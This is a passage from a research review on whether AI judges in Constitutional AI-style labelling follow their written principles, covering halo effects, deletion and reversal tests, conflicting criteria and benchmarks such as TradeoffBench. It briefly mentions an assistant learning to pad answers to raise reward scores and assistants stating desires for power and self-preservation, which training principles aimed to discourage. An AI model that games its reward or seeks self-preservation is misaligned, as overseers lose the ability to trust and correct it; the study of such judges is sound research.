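where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average one. A judge that always averaged its five scores would have an $R^2$ of 1. One whose verdicts had nothing to do with its scores would be close to 0.

The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B with written reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 70.8% with reasoning and between 87.4% and 90.5% without. Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. One would expect scores for completeness and conciseness, for example, to differ fairly often, because adding detail makes an answer longer. Correlations this high suggest a strong halo effect, in which the judge decides which answer is better and then scores it higher on every criterion.

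The two findings are hard to reconcile, because if one impression determined all five scores and the verdict, the scores should predict the verdict very well. GPT-4o-mini's scores come reasonably close to doing so, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's do not. Random error may explain this, since it would weaken the link in individual comparisons but largely cancel out when many are combined into rankings. In the benchmark's final rankings, the scores did account for almost all of the differences in the overall result.

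The 90% figure also has some ordinary explanations. Feuer and colleagues could not extract 13% to 21% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the runs without reasoning, and recorded these as ties. The prompt also told judges to weigh the criteria differently for different tasks, while the equation uses the same weights for every task. A judge that gave the most weight to correctness in a maths problem and to style in a poem would be following its instructions but would still score lower on schematic adherence. The figure is good evidence that this judge's scores were a poor account of its verdicts, but much weaker evidence that the verdicts came from a stable preference of the judge's own.

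### Good answers are often good in several ways

The main reply to the halo argument is that criterion scores can move together because the qualities themselves do. A capable model tends to write answers that are more accurate, more complete and better phrased than a weak model's. The answers behind the 0.93 correlations came from models as different as GPT-4 and the tiny OPT-125M, and even a perfect judge would put GPT-4 ahead on most criteria. The overlap also increased because the prompt included a statement that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

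To find out how much of the correlation between criteria comes from the judge, researchers need to know what marks an error-free judge would have given. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist and a known correct mark for every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable marks for 180 of them. The items were nearly independent by design, with an average correlation of 0.098 in the correct marks. The judge's marks had the same average correlation to three decimal places, so this judge could judge each criterion separately, at least on plain factual items.

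Zhu also ran simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. A standard measure of consistency between items went from 0.01 to 0.68. This measure is therefore of little use for assessing a judge unless it is compared with the same measure for correct marks. Comparing several judges on one benchmark, as Feuer and colleagues did, is fairer because the judges all score the same answers. But Zhu points out that a judge can still look more consistent by making the same mistake repeatedly.

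In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays in Portuguese and English. The models' scores on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, and those of trained human raters on the English essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. Sunkavalli then removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality and the rater's strictness could explain, and measured the correlation in what was left. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the models and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 for the models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters.

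An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for models and humans, had pointed slightly the other way, and Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. There is still no good evidence here that halo affects models more than trained people, but it does affect models. When Sunkavalli asked for each criterion in a separate request, the leftover correlation fell by half, and real similarities between the qualities cannot explain that drop. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt. The original Constitutional AI procedure avoids much of this by supplying one principle at a time, but a judge that receives a whole constitution at once is more exposed to these effects.

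The same reply weakens the evidence from adding or removing criteria. Accuracy and completeness usually favour the answer that a judge would have chosen anyway, so a deletion test cannot show whether the judge ignored the written criteria or already preferred the answers they favour. This limits what can be concluded from Ansari and colleagues' 91.5% agreement and from Murugadoss and colleagues' results. The larger gains on unusual criteria count against the view that instructions hardly matter.

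Some evidence still supports this view. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cannot explain the difference. Judges placed their own answers 1.26 positions higher on average without the criteria and 1.22 higher with them, so the five explicit criteria barely reduced the preference. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest effect in the main experiment, at 2.94 positions out of a possible seven. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so they were probably responding to a familiar style rather than favouring a name.

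Bagaria and colleagues found that judges rarely changed their marks when a criterion was reversed. This also remains evidence for the view, except for any reversed criteria that were badly written, because general quality cannot justify the same mark under opposite requirements.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by editing answers in ways that changed one relevant property and little else. Seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators established which edits should change the verdict. With the scoring threshold set to keep verdicts stable under harmless edits, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after those edits, but changed only 31.9% after edits that should have changed them. The experiment shows that a judge can be very consistent under harmless edits while missing most of the changes that matter to its criterion. It does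 not show how the judges would respond to a new principle, because the criterion stayed the same throughout.

All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases, such as every river basin instead of one, than when it became more confident through words like "substantially". The average gap was about 12 percentage points. A single overall impression of quality would not obviously produce that difference, so the judges were probably using the criterion to some extent, though not very well.

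## The view that the principles repeat what the judge already prefers

A label that stays the same after a researcher deletes a principle may have been right to begin with. Many judges are assistants whose developers have already trained them to be honest, polite and careful about harm, and constitutions mostly require the same things. For example, Bai and colleagues used a principle instructing the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A judge with that training would usually choose the same response without the instruction. On this view, labels that barely change show that the earlier training worked.

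Principles that repeat the judge's existing preferences would also do little harm. The preference model is trained only on the labels, so the assistant turns out the same whether the judge picked the polite response because of the principle or because it already preferred polite responses. A developer who wants a harmless assistant needs correct labels, and a judge with good preferences will supply them.

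Some older experiments fit this account well. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives a short constitution from existing preference labels to help a judge reproduce them. It then compares a judge given that constitution with a default judge asked only to pick the best output. In a small test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, one set of 30 pairs had labels favouring truthful, helpful and polite answers. The default judge already agreed with nearly all of these labels, so the constitution could add little. Another set had labels based on arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream, and the constitution clearly improved agreement on that set.

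They also used human labels for 648 pairs from AlpacaEval. With the ordinary labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. When the researchers reversed the labels and derived new constitutions from them, the constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels from 27% to 66%. GPT-4o could evidently depart from its defaults when a constitution required it, so an inability to follow constitutions can't explain why the ordinary ones added nothing. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same reversed constitutions, so this reasoning doesn't extend to every judge.

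### Redundancy, neglect and compliance

To find out which explanation applies to a pair, a researcher needs three labels: the judge's default, the one the principle implies, and the one the judge gives when the principle is in the prompt. If the default is A, the other two labels can combine in four ways.

| Default label | Principle-implied label | Observed label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
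| A | A | A | Redundancy: the principle adds nothing |
| A | B | A | Neglect: the judge ignores the principle |
| A | B | B | Compliance: the judge gives up its default for the label the principle requires |
| A | A | B | Error: the judge abandons a default that was already correct |

The label that a principle implies has to come from careful human readers. If the judge supplies it, every mistake the judge makes in reading the principle will look like compliance.

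Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the principle clearly favours one response in each. The judge's default label already matches the principle on 850 of them (agreement pairs) and contradicts it on the other 150 (conflict pairs). A judge that never reads the principle still gives the required label 85% of the time, which could easily pass for good performance. A judge that follows the principle perfectly scores 100%. If the researcher deletes the principle, the first judge changes none of its labels and the second changes 150, or 15%. Only the conflict pairs distinguish the two judges, because both give the same labels on the agreement pairs.

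Most real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the share of pairs that are conflict pairs, and $k$ the share of those on which the judge complies. Leaving aside errors and random variation, the judge's match with the principle and the share of labels that deletion changes are

$$M = (1 - c) + ck \qquad\qquad \Delta = ck$$

With $c = 0.15$ and $k = 0.5$, the judge matches the principle on 92.5% of pairs, and deleting the principle changes 7.5% of its labels. The same 7.5% would change for a perfectly compliant judge with half as many conflict pairs, or for a judge that complied only a tenth of the time on a set where three quarters of the pairs were conflicts. We therefore can't infer much about compliance from a low deletion rate without knowing how many pairs were conflicts.

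### What a reversal changes

Reversing the principle turns the 850 agreement pairs into conflict pairs, because the judge's default label is now wrong for all of them. The 150 original conflict pairs become agreement pairs. Every pair is therefore a conflict pair under one of the two versions of the principle.

| Judge | Match with the original principle | Labels changed by deletion | Labels changed as required by reversal |
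|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the principle | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Complies on half of conflict pairs | 92.5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| Follows the principle perfectly | 100% | 15% | 100% |

The 50% in the middle row consists of 425 of the 850 former agreement pairs and 75 of the 150 original conflict pairs. If the judge is equally compliant under both versions, the directed flip rate is $k$, however many conflict pairs the set originally contained. Reversal also requires fewer pairs. A researcher who wants 100 conflict pairs would have to collect about 670 pairs from an unselected set like this one, but could get them by reversing the principle on 100 pairs.

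Equal compliance is a strong assumption, though. A judge might follow a principle that favours a slightly blunter answer than it would have chosen, but not one that favours the more dishonest of two answers. Reversal would then underestimate the judge's compliance on the conflicts that an ordinary constitution produces. Compliance on the original 150 conflict pairs is therefore worth reporting too, especially when a reversed principle would require something harmful. Still, the low reversal rates that Bagaria and colleagues observed are hard to attribute to redundancy.

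Models can appear to follow instructions well when the instructions match their habits, as an older classification experiment shows. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, gave models simple tasks such as deciding whether a film review was favourable, and told them which word to output for each answer. Some instructions used the natural word, some used a meaningless one such as "foo", and some swapped the words so that a favourable review required "negative". The choice among natural words made little difference, and the strongest models did almost as well with meaningless ones. Compared with natural words, swapped words lowered accuracy by 11.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 15.7 points for GPT-4, both now long out of date. A test with only natural instructions would have missed these drops, including the larger one for GPT-4,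 the stronger model overall.

### An accidental swap test

One experiment in the research on constitutions comes close to a swap test, although its purpose was to check a judge before using it for something else. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B could choose a response according to a principle. They wrote 50 examples by hand to test ten principles. Each example had a user's question, a response that fitted the principle and one that did not. The judge saw every example in both response orders, which made 100 prompts, and chose the intended response in 90.0% of them.

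The researchers then paired each question with the nine principles it had not been written for, producing 900 mismatched prompts. The judge still chose the originally intended response in 77.1% of them. A judge that always picked the first response would have scored 50%, so position bias cannot explain this result. Changing the principle lowered the rate by only 12.9 percentage points.

Kyrychenko and colleagues explain that the other principles mostly applied to these questions too. This is plausible, since a response written to be respectful may also be more honest or less harmful. If so, the mismatched principle often required the same label as the original, and the judge was right to keep it.

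The figures alone cannot confirm this explanation, because at least two different kinds of judge could have produced them. The first follows any applicable principle 90% of the time and guesses when none applies. It would score 77.1% if the mismatched principles applied to about 68% of the prompts. The second is unaffected by mismatched principles and prefers the intended response 77.1% of the time, perhaps because the researchers wrote the intended responses better. For this judge, the correct principle would correct a little over half of the remaining 22.9% of labels, provided it made none of the correct labels wrong.

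Kyrychenko and colleagues do not report a run without a principle, which would have given the default labels. They also do not report how many mismatched principles actually applied. With both, a researcher could sort the prompts into agreement and conflict pairs and calculate compliance directly. The 900 prompts also reuse the same 50 pairs of responses, so they provide much less independent evidence than 900 prompts with different pairs would.

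Their main experiment gives better evidence that the wording had some effect. Llama-3-8B applied each of 185 principles to 1,800 conversations with known human choices. On the helpfulness conversations, it matched the human choice 68.5% of the time when told simply to choose the better answer, and 58.6% of the time on average when given a principle. The typical principle therefore changed at least about a tenth of the labels the judge gave under the plain instruction, which is probably close to its default. Some of those changes may have been confusion, since many principles had no bearing on the conversation, but so many changes would be unlikely if every principle were redundant.

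### Fewer principles, and vaguer ones

If principles mostly repeat what the judge prefers, removing some of them or making them less specific should have little effect. Bai and colleagues tested the first of these in 2022 by varying the number of principles the assistant used to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A preference model then scored the rewritten answers for harmlessness, and the number of principles had no significant effect on the scores.

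This result can be over-read, because it comes from the rewriting stage and involves no preference labels. Bai and colleagues also describe many of their 16 principles as quite similar, dealing with harmfulness in a general way. Adding another such principle is more like rewording the instructions than changing what they ask for, so even a model that followed every principle perfectly would show little change. The scores could also stay level while the answers changed, and the researchers thought that more principles did make the answers more varied. If mixing principles at the labelling stage made the preference model more robust, the principles must have affected some labels, since mixing 16 principles that the judge ignored would have had the same effect as using one.

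Kyrychenko and colleagues found a similar overlap when they trained models. From 58 principles in Anthropic's constitution, they used a statistical method to pick 15 that were stable and not too repetitive. A model trained with the 15 resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, better than one trained with all 58 (0.679 against 0.580). It did slightly worse on a test of misuse (0.688 against 0.700). This suggests that many of the principles repeated one another. It does not show that they repeated the judge's defaults, because even near-identical principles could require something the judge would not have chosen without them.

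Kundu and colleagues made the principles vaguer. They first wrote four principles against each of five behaviours they wanted to discourage in an assistant's answers: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, insistence on having an identity of its own, and a tendency to seek risk. A judge used these principles to label pairs of answers. The same judge then labelled the same pairs under a constitution that required only what was best for humanity. This constitution consisted of nine wordings of roughly the same idea, though people often describe it as a single principle. The software drew one wording at random for each pair.

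The questions, the answers and the judge stayed the same, so this was a true swap test of the labels. But Kundu and colleagues did not report how many labels changed. They trained a preference model on each set of labels and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the harmless answer on nine sets of test questions. For some behaviours, the model trained under the general constitution did almost as well as the one trained under the specific principles. But on questions about the assistant's identity, the model trained under the general constitution preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest this behaviour has a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

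Apart from chance variation in training, only the principles can explain that gap, so at least some labels depended on the text. The close results on other behaviours are harder to interpret, because the judge may have followed two constitutions that required the same labels, or it may have preferred those labels regardless of the text. Only a run without a principle could have distinguished these explanations. The usual argument for redundancy also applies less directly here, because the judge had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, so any preference it had for harmless answers came from its pretraining text and the worked examples in its prompt.

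That preference may have been quite broad. In another part of the study, Kundu and colleagues used the general constitution to label 97,706 pairs of answers to a wider range of questions. The resulting preference model was better at recognising ordinary harmful responses than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitution contained nothing specific about insults or illegal advice, so the judge must already have had most of its understanding of harm.

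The general constitution seemed to work only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It worked much less well at 52 billion, even though the judge's labels were the same. A researcher who had trained only the smaller model might have blamed the judge for ignoring the constitution, when the smaller model had failed to learn from the judge's labels.

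A principle as general as "do what's best for humanity" is likely to repeat what the judge already prefers, because the judge takes both its reading of the phrase and its default preferences from the same training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that any resulting bias may be difficult to detect before deployment. Agreement between the judge's labels and its own reading of the principle doesn't show that either matches what the people who wrote the principle intended.

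### When the text and the defaults come apart

The main objection to treating low sensitivity as harmless is that redundancy holds only for a particular judge and a particular text, and developers change both. A principle that adds nothing for one judge may matter a good deal to another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, measured how accurately judges picked the correct response with and without principles. On a set of difficult chat questions, the results were:

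| Judge | No principles | Principles it wrote itself | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

Principles that a judge writes for itself should be among the most redundant, and GPT-4o's own principles made almost no difference to its accuracy. Those that had led GPT-4o to the correct answer raised its accuracy on chat questions by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 8.9. Filtering by correct answers probably inflates both gains, and on a second set of questions, about following precise instructions, each judge gained less than two points. Still, at least 8.9% of Gemma's verdicts on the chat questions must have changed, so the same principles were far from redundant for the weaker judge.

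Clifford and colleagues make a related point about models that produce different labels from the same constitution. They argue that part of a judge's accuracy comes from its own implicit policy, which can determine which principles matter and add criteria that the constitution lacks. A developer who replaces the judge also replaces that policy, even if the constitution stays the same. They suggest looking for the fragile parts of a constitution before training by having a different model apply it and checking which labels change.

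Editing the principle can also reduce how well the judge's labels match it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example amends the principle so that it favours the other response on 200 of the 850 agreement pairs. A judge that never reads the principle gives the same labels as before, but its match with the text falls from 85% to 65%. Deleting the amended principle still changes none of its labels, so a developer who took that result as a sign of redundancy the first time would not discover the problem by repeating the test.

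A judge's existing preferences can also match the written principles for the wrong reason. Findeis and colleagues note that quite different constitutions may reproduce the same labels equally well. When they derived constitutions from the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, three of the six runs produced principles favouring verbose or redundant responses, though the human annotators probably had no such rule in mind. A judge that prefers long answers could agree with a principle about thoroughness on most pairs, because thorough answers tend to be long. It would start to misjudge answers once the assistant learned to pad them, which reinforcement learning encourages if padding raises scores.

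People who think this redundancy is harmless can reply that developers choose the judge and the text together and can check how much the judge's preferences overlap with the text. The overlap may well be large, because many principles are uncontroversial. In Kyrychenko and colleagues' list, the principle of choosing the "least threatening or aggressive" response appears both among Anthropic's principles and among those that members of the public most agreed with. When labels don't change for a principle like this one, a reasonable first guess is that it repeats what the judge already prefers.

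This view is much less plausible for principles written to correct a fault. The wording against preachiness, for example, is useful only on pairs where the judge would otherwise have chosen the preachier response. Such pairs may be a small share of the data, but the summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues suggested that small differences in labels can have visible effects. A judge that ignored the principle on all 150 conflict pairs in the earlier example would still have an overall match of 85%, but its compliance rate, which measures whether the principle had any effect, would be zero.

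## The view that the text leaves the choice open and the judge fills the gap

Sometimes even a careful reader can't work out which response the principles require, though the explanations so far assume otherwise. Two principles may favour different responses, a word may have several reasonable meanings, or none of the principles may apply to the pair. In these cases the constitution underdetermines the label, but the judge has to give one anyway, so it adds a premise of its own. On this view, when labels barely change after the principles are reworded, the constitution is often at fault.

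A judge can read every principle correctly and still keep the same label when one of them is edited. Suppose it receives five principles together, and on some pair four favour response A and one favours B. The constitution has no rule for conflicts, so the judge adds one and picks A because more principles favour it. No edit to a single principle can change that label, because at least three would still favour A. A second judge might treat the one principle that favours B as the most important and choose B. Reversing that principle would change the second judge's label, but editing any of the other four would not. The two judges agree about what each principle means but respond differently to edits because each has added a different rule for conflicts.

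### Conflict, silence and vague words

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a clearly written principle can still leave open which features of a situation matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much it should count against others. Drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, Razeghi argues that someone has to make these decisions case by case, even with a longer list of principles. If the judge makes them, a single label for A or B does not show what they were.

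*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often principles leave the choice between two responses open. The study sorted pairs of responses into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either. The study used the 21 seed principles from Collective Constitutional AI and two public sets of human preference labels about safety. GPT-4o judged which response, if any, each principle favoured, taking one principle at a time. Between 15% and 20% of pairs were conflicts.

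Buyl and colleagues also inferred how different annotators ranked the principles, based on which principle their choices followed when two conflicted. The people who labelled the first dataset gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now superseded, mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. Depending on the model, 35% to 53% of all pairs of principles were in the opposite order from the human ranking on the first dataset, and 16% to 25% on the second. Replacing the human annotators with one of these models would therefore have changed the priorities even if the written principles stayed the same.

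The main weakness of the study is that GPT-4o alone judged what each principle favoured, and another model might have found more or fewer conflicts. GPT-4o's own choices went against a consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the human labels in the first dataset, but each consensus came from GPT-4o's own readings of the principles.

Conflicts between principles still affect the labels in Anthropic's original procedure, even though the judge sees only one principle per comparison. Software draws that principle at random, which settles conflicts by giving each principle the same chance, although nobody decided that they should count equally. If nine of 16 principles favour A on a pair and seven favour B, a judge that follows them all will choose A in about 56% of draws. Reversing one of the nine makes the split eight to eight and lowers the figure to 50%.

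### The missing rule for combining principles

Work on reconstructing constitutions has produced some direct measurements of how much this missing rule matters. In Findeis and colleagues' method, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes principles that might explain the choice in each labelled pair, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software keeps the principles whose results best match the original labels. Finally, a judge uses the finished list to try to reproduce the labels. Findeis and colleagues acknowledged that this last step leaves room for interpretation, because the list may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

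Clifford and colleagues divide this work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to a pair and votes for A, B, or "not applicable". An executor turns the constitution into one label. When a judge reads a constitution and answers directly, it interprets the principles and combines them in one step, and nobody can see what rule it used. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate a constitution and its executor as a single system.

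To show that the executor matters, they kept the principles fixed and changed only the way of combining them. One executor was a language model that read a list of 30 principles and chose a response. Another took the majority of the annotator's separate votes. They compared the two in 18 configurations, using six models on three datasets of chatbot conversations. On average, the two executors gave the same label for 73.4% of pairs, so the choice of executor changed more than a quarter of the labels.

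Some of that gap probably comes from pairs that few or no principles address, rather than from conflicts between principles. The original method produced many narrow principles, including one about using more specific hashtags. On the training data, the average principle applied to between 7% and 26% of pairs, depending on the configuration, so only about two to eight of the 30 principles applied to a typical pair. With so few votes, ties must be fairly common, and the majority vote settled them in favour of whichever response came first. The language model could read both responses in full and choose on other grounds. The constitution leaves the choice open in both cases, but its writers would need to add or broaden principles to fix the lack of coverage, and set priorities among them to fix the conflicts.

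Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles. Their procedure discards weak candidates early and asks the discoverer to rewrite mediocre ones after showing it examples where they succeeded and failed. Many of the rewritten principles contain their own exceptions. One calls for correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", so the judge doesn't have to resolve that conflict itself. With the refined principles, agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78.4%.

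The two executors also became about equally good at reproducing human choices:

| Principles | Language model's match with human labels | Majority vote's match with human labels | Agreement between the two executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Refined | 65.5% | 64.6% | 78.4% |

One would expect this if the language model had been filling gaps in the original text. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence intervals around the two agreement rates extend about four points either way and overlap. Even after refinement, more than a fifth of the labels depended on how the executor combined the principles.

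### Different readings of one principle

A rule for combining principles would not help if judges disagreed about what each principle favours. Clifford and colleagues had different models apply the same principles and looked at pairs where both models considered a principle applicable. The models chose the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones, so rewriting hardly helped here, although it had brought the executors closer together.

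Clifford and colleagues report that when one model applied the same principles again, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. Roughly eight points of disagreement therefore seem to come from differences between the models. The other 20 or so occur even when the same model applies the same principle twice. Some of that may be ordinary randomness, but a vague principle would also make a model's votes less stable, because neither response clearly fits it better.

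Similar disagreements arise when judges apply rules to one response at a time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models then decided whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%.

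The measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a conversation counts as a disagreement if even one of the five models dissents. If each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, about half of the conversations would show some disagreement. But reaching 85% would require a rate of roughly 32% per model, which is hard to attribute to occasional slips.

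He and colleagues traced part of the problem to how broadly the models read a rule. A judge told to minimise harm might count only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damage to someone's reputation. The models tended to read rules broadly, but not in every case. The researchers then added instructions for interpreting the five most disputed rules, adapted from the principles courts use to read statutes. Disagreement on all five rules was at or near its highest without any such instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

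All five judges were given the same rule with and without these instructions, so the original wording must have left some of the choice to them. But the people who write a constitution may have good reasons for leaving it open. He et al. note that legislators often choose broad wording so that people can agree on it and adapt it to new circumstances. In law, courts and agencies settle the details later and usually publish their reasons. An AI judge settles them thousands of times during training, and its labels don't include reasons.

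### Calculating whether the text picks a winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for conflicts between criteria. Its example is a question about how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria, and a response scores 1 for each criterion it passes and 0 for each it fails.

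| Criterion | A | B | Difference | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about the cost | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single option | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B scores 0.30. Under the second, the totals are reversed. The rubric permits both weightings and everything between them. To find out whether it favours a response, Pan and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest possible lead for A:

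$$\left[\ \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\ ,\ \ \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\ \right]$$

Here $x_k$ is the difference between the responses on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, and $W$ is the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. A wins under every permitted weighting if both ends of the interval are above zero, and B wins if both are below. In the travel example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric does not determine a winner. If a judge names one anyway without stating the weighting it relied on, Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion. The term describes only the judge's output, not what happens inside the model.

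The same calculation shows how an edit should affect the label. If the rubric's author adds that the first two criteria must carry at least 60% of the weight, A leads by 0.20 to 0.40 and becomes the required label. If a researcher instead reverses the last criterion to require more than 12 words, A passes three criteria, B passes one, and A leads by 0.30 to 0.70. A judge that had already chosen A should therefore keep its label. A researcher who expected every reversal to change the label would wrongly count this as a failure.

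Classifying a result as neglect or redundancy requires comparing the judge's label with the principle-implied label, which an underdetermined pair does not have. An unchanged label on such a pair is therefore neither neglect nor redundancy, and a changed label is not compliance. The directed flip rate already excludes these pairs, so researchers should report separately how the judge decided them. They also need to check the text both before and after an edit because, as the travel example shows, an edit can create a required label where there was none.

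The view that the text leaves the choice open is most plausible when the judge receives many principles at once or when the principles use broad terms such as "harm". It does not explain why a judge gives the same label under a principle and its reversal when independent readers agree that the two favour different responses.

### Judges that choose a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench benchmark to see what judges do when criteria conflict. It contains 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems, such as which of two numbers is larger. Software scores every answer on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer is better than the other on at least one criterion. The rest are control pairs, in which the answers are equal on every criterion or one is better on some criteria and worse on none.

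In the main test, the judges received an explicit rule for reaching a verdict and a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, but not the answers themselves. They were to choose an answer if it had all the advantages and return "underdetermined" if both answers had some. The prompt forbade them to invent weights or priorities, or to go by the majority of criteria.

Six open models, running without written reasoning, got every control pair right. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. When Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 577 choices stayed with the same answer. All 577 favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, although the prompt had banned deciding that way.

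That pattern covers only part of the behaviour. In the original order, the six models named a winner 2,233 times, and only about a quarter of those choices stayed the same when the answers were swapped. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 766 of the 1,345 pairs, so much of what looks like a hidden value judgment in that model is position bias. The 577 choices also involve only 282 different pairs, because several models often made the same choice.

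One objection to using these results as evidence about incomplete constitutions is that the prompt was complete. It told the judges to answer "underdetermined" on pairs where the principles conflicted, but they gave other answers. They were therefore failing to follow instructions, much as the view based on the judge's own preferences would predict.

The objection is right about this experiment, but better instruction-following nearly eliminates the problem. Pan and colleagues gave three models every combination of advantages on five criteria, with the same kind of explicit rule. The models named unsupported winners in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments with written reasoning turned off, and in two with it turned on. If failure to obey fully explained the problem, a judge that obeyed the explicit rule should have no trouble once the rule was removed.

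In one test of this view, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers for 200 of the conflict pairs, in both orders. In 400 judgments under the explicit rule, it never named an unsupported winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs unspecified and asked for an overall assessment, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, although it could still have answered "underdetermined". Its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 176, its answer included no premise explaining why one set of advantages outweighed the other.

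The model again appears to have counted the criteria on which each answer was better. When each answer was better on one criterion, it named a winner in 8 of 148 judgments. When the split was two to one, it named a winner in 103 of 156, and at four to one in 23 of 24. Whenever it named a winner in these uneven splits, it chose the answer that was better on more criteria. Counting is a reasonable rule, but it treats correctness and the use of a required word as equally important, which many rubric writers would object to.

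This comparison changed the output format along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. The tasks were also artificial. On 23 more realistic pairs with a conflict and 50 controls, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 judgments where its own scores conflicted, but it stated a premise in 29 of them. A judge that states its premise is still adding to the rubric, but the rubric's author can read the premise and object to it.

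Preference labelling probably leaves more of the choice to the judge than either version of this test, because a judge in Constitutional AI can normally choose only A or B. The closest it can come to answering "underdetermined" is a soft label near 0.5. Pan and colleagues gave the six open models an ordinary prompt that asked which answer was better and allowed a tie. The models still named a winner on at least 96.6% of a subset of 849 conflict pairs.

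These experiments suggest a practical way to tell whether the constitution or the judge is at fault. Researchers can add the missing priority to the constitution and have the judge label the same pairs again. The fault lies with the original text if the new labels follow that priority, and with the judge if they don't.

Even when the text states the priority among criteria, the judge still has to interpret each criterion. Pan and colleagues used the 23 realistic conflict pairs, on which four human raters had agreed about which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. Given those ratings, GPT-6.1-sol should have declined to name a winner every time under the explicit rule, but it named one in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In each case it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which differed from the human ones. People also differ in how they score responses. When Pan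 and colleagues applied the rule to a person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other people.

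## The view that judges can be trained to follow the text

A judge may ignore a clear principle because nothing in its training made the principle useful. Most training data for judges attach a single label to each pair of responses. A model can learn these labels from the responses alone, so training doesn't penalize it for ignoring the principle. People who think this can be fixed want training data that give the same responses different labels under different principles.

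Training usually penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the label in the data. Suppose one pair appears under many principles, and a share $q$ of them require B while the rest require A. A model that ignores the principles has to give the same probabilities every time. Its best option is to give B a probability of $q$, which makes its average penalty

$$H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

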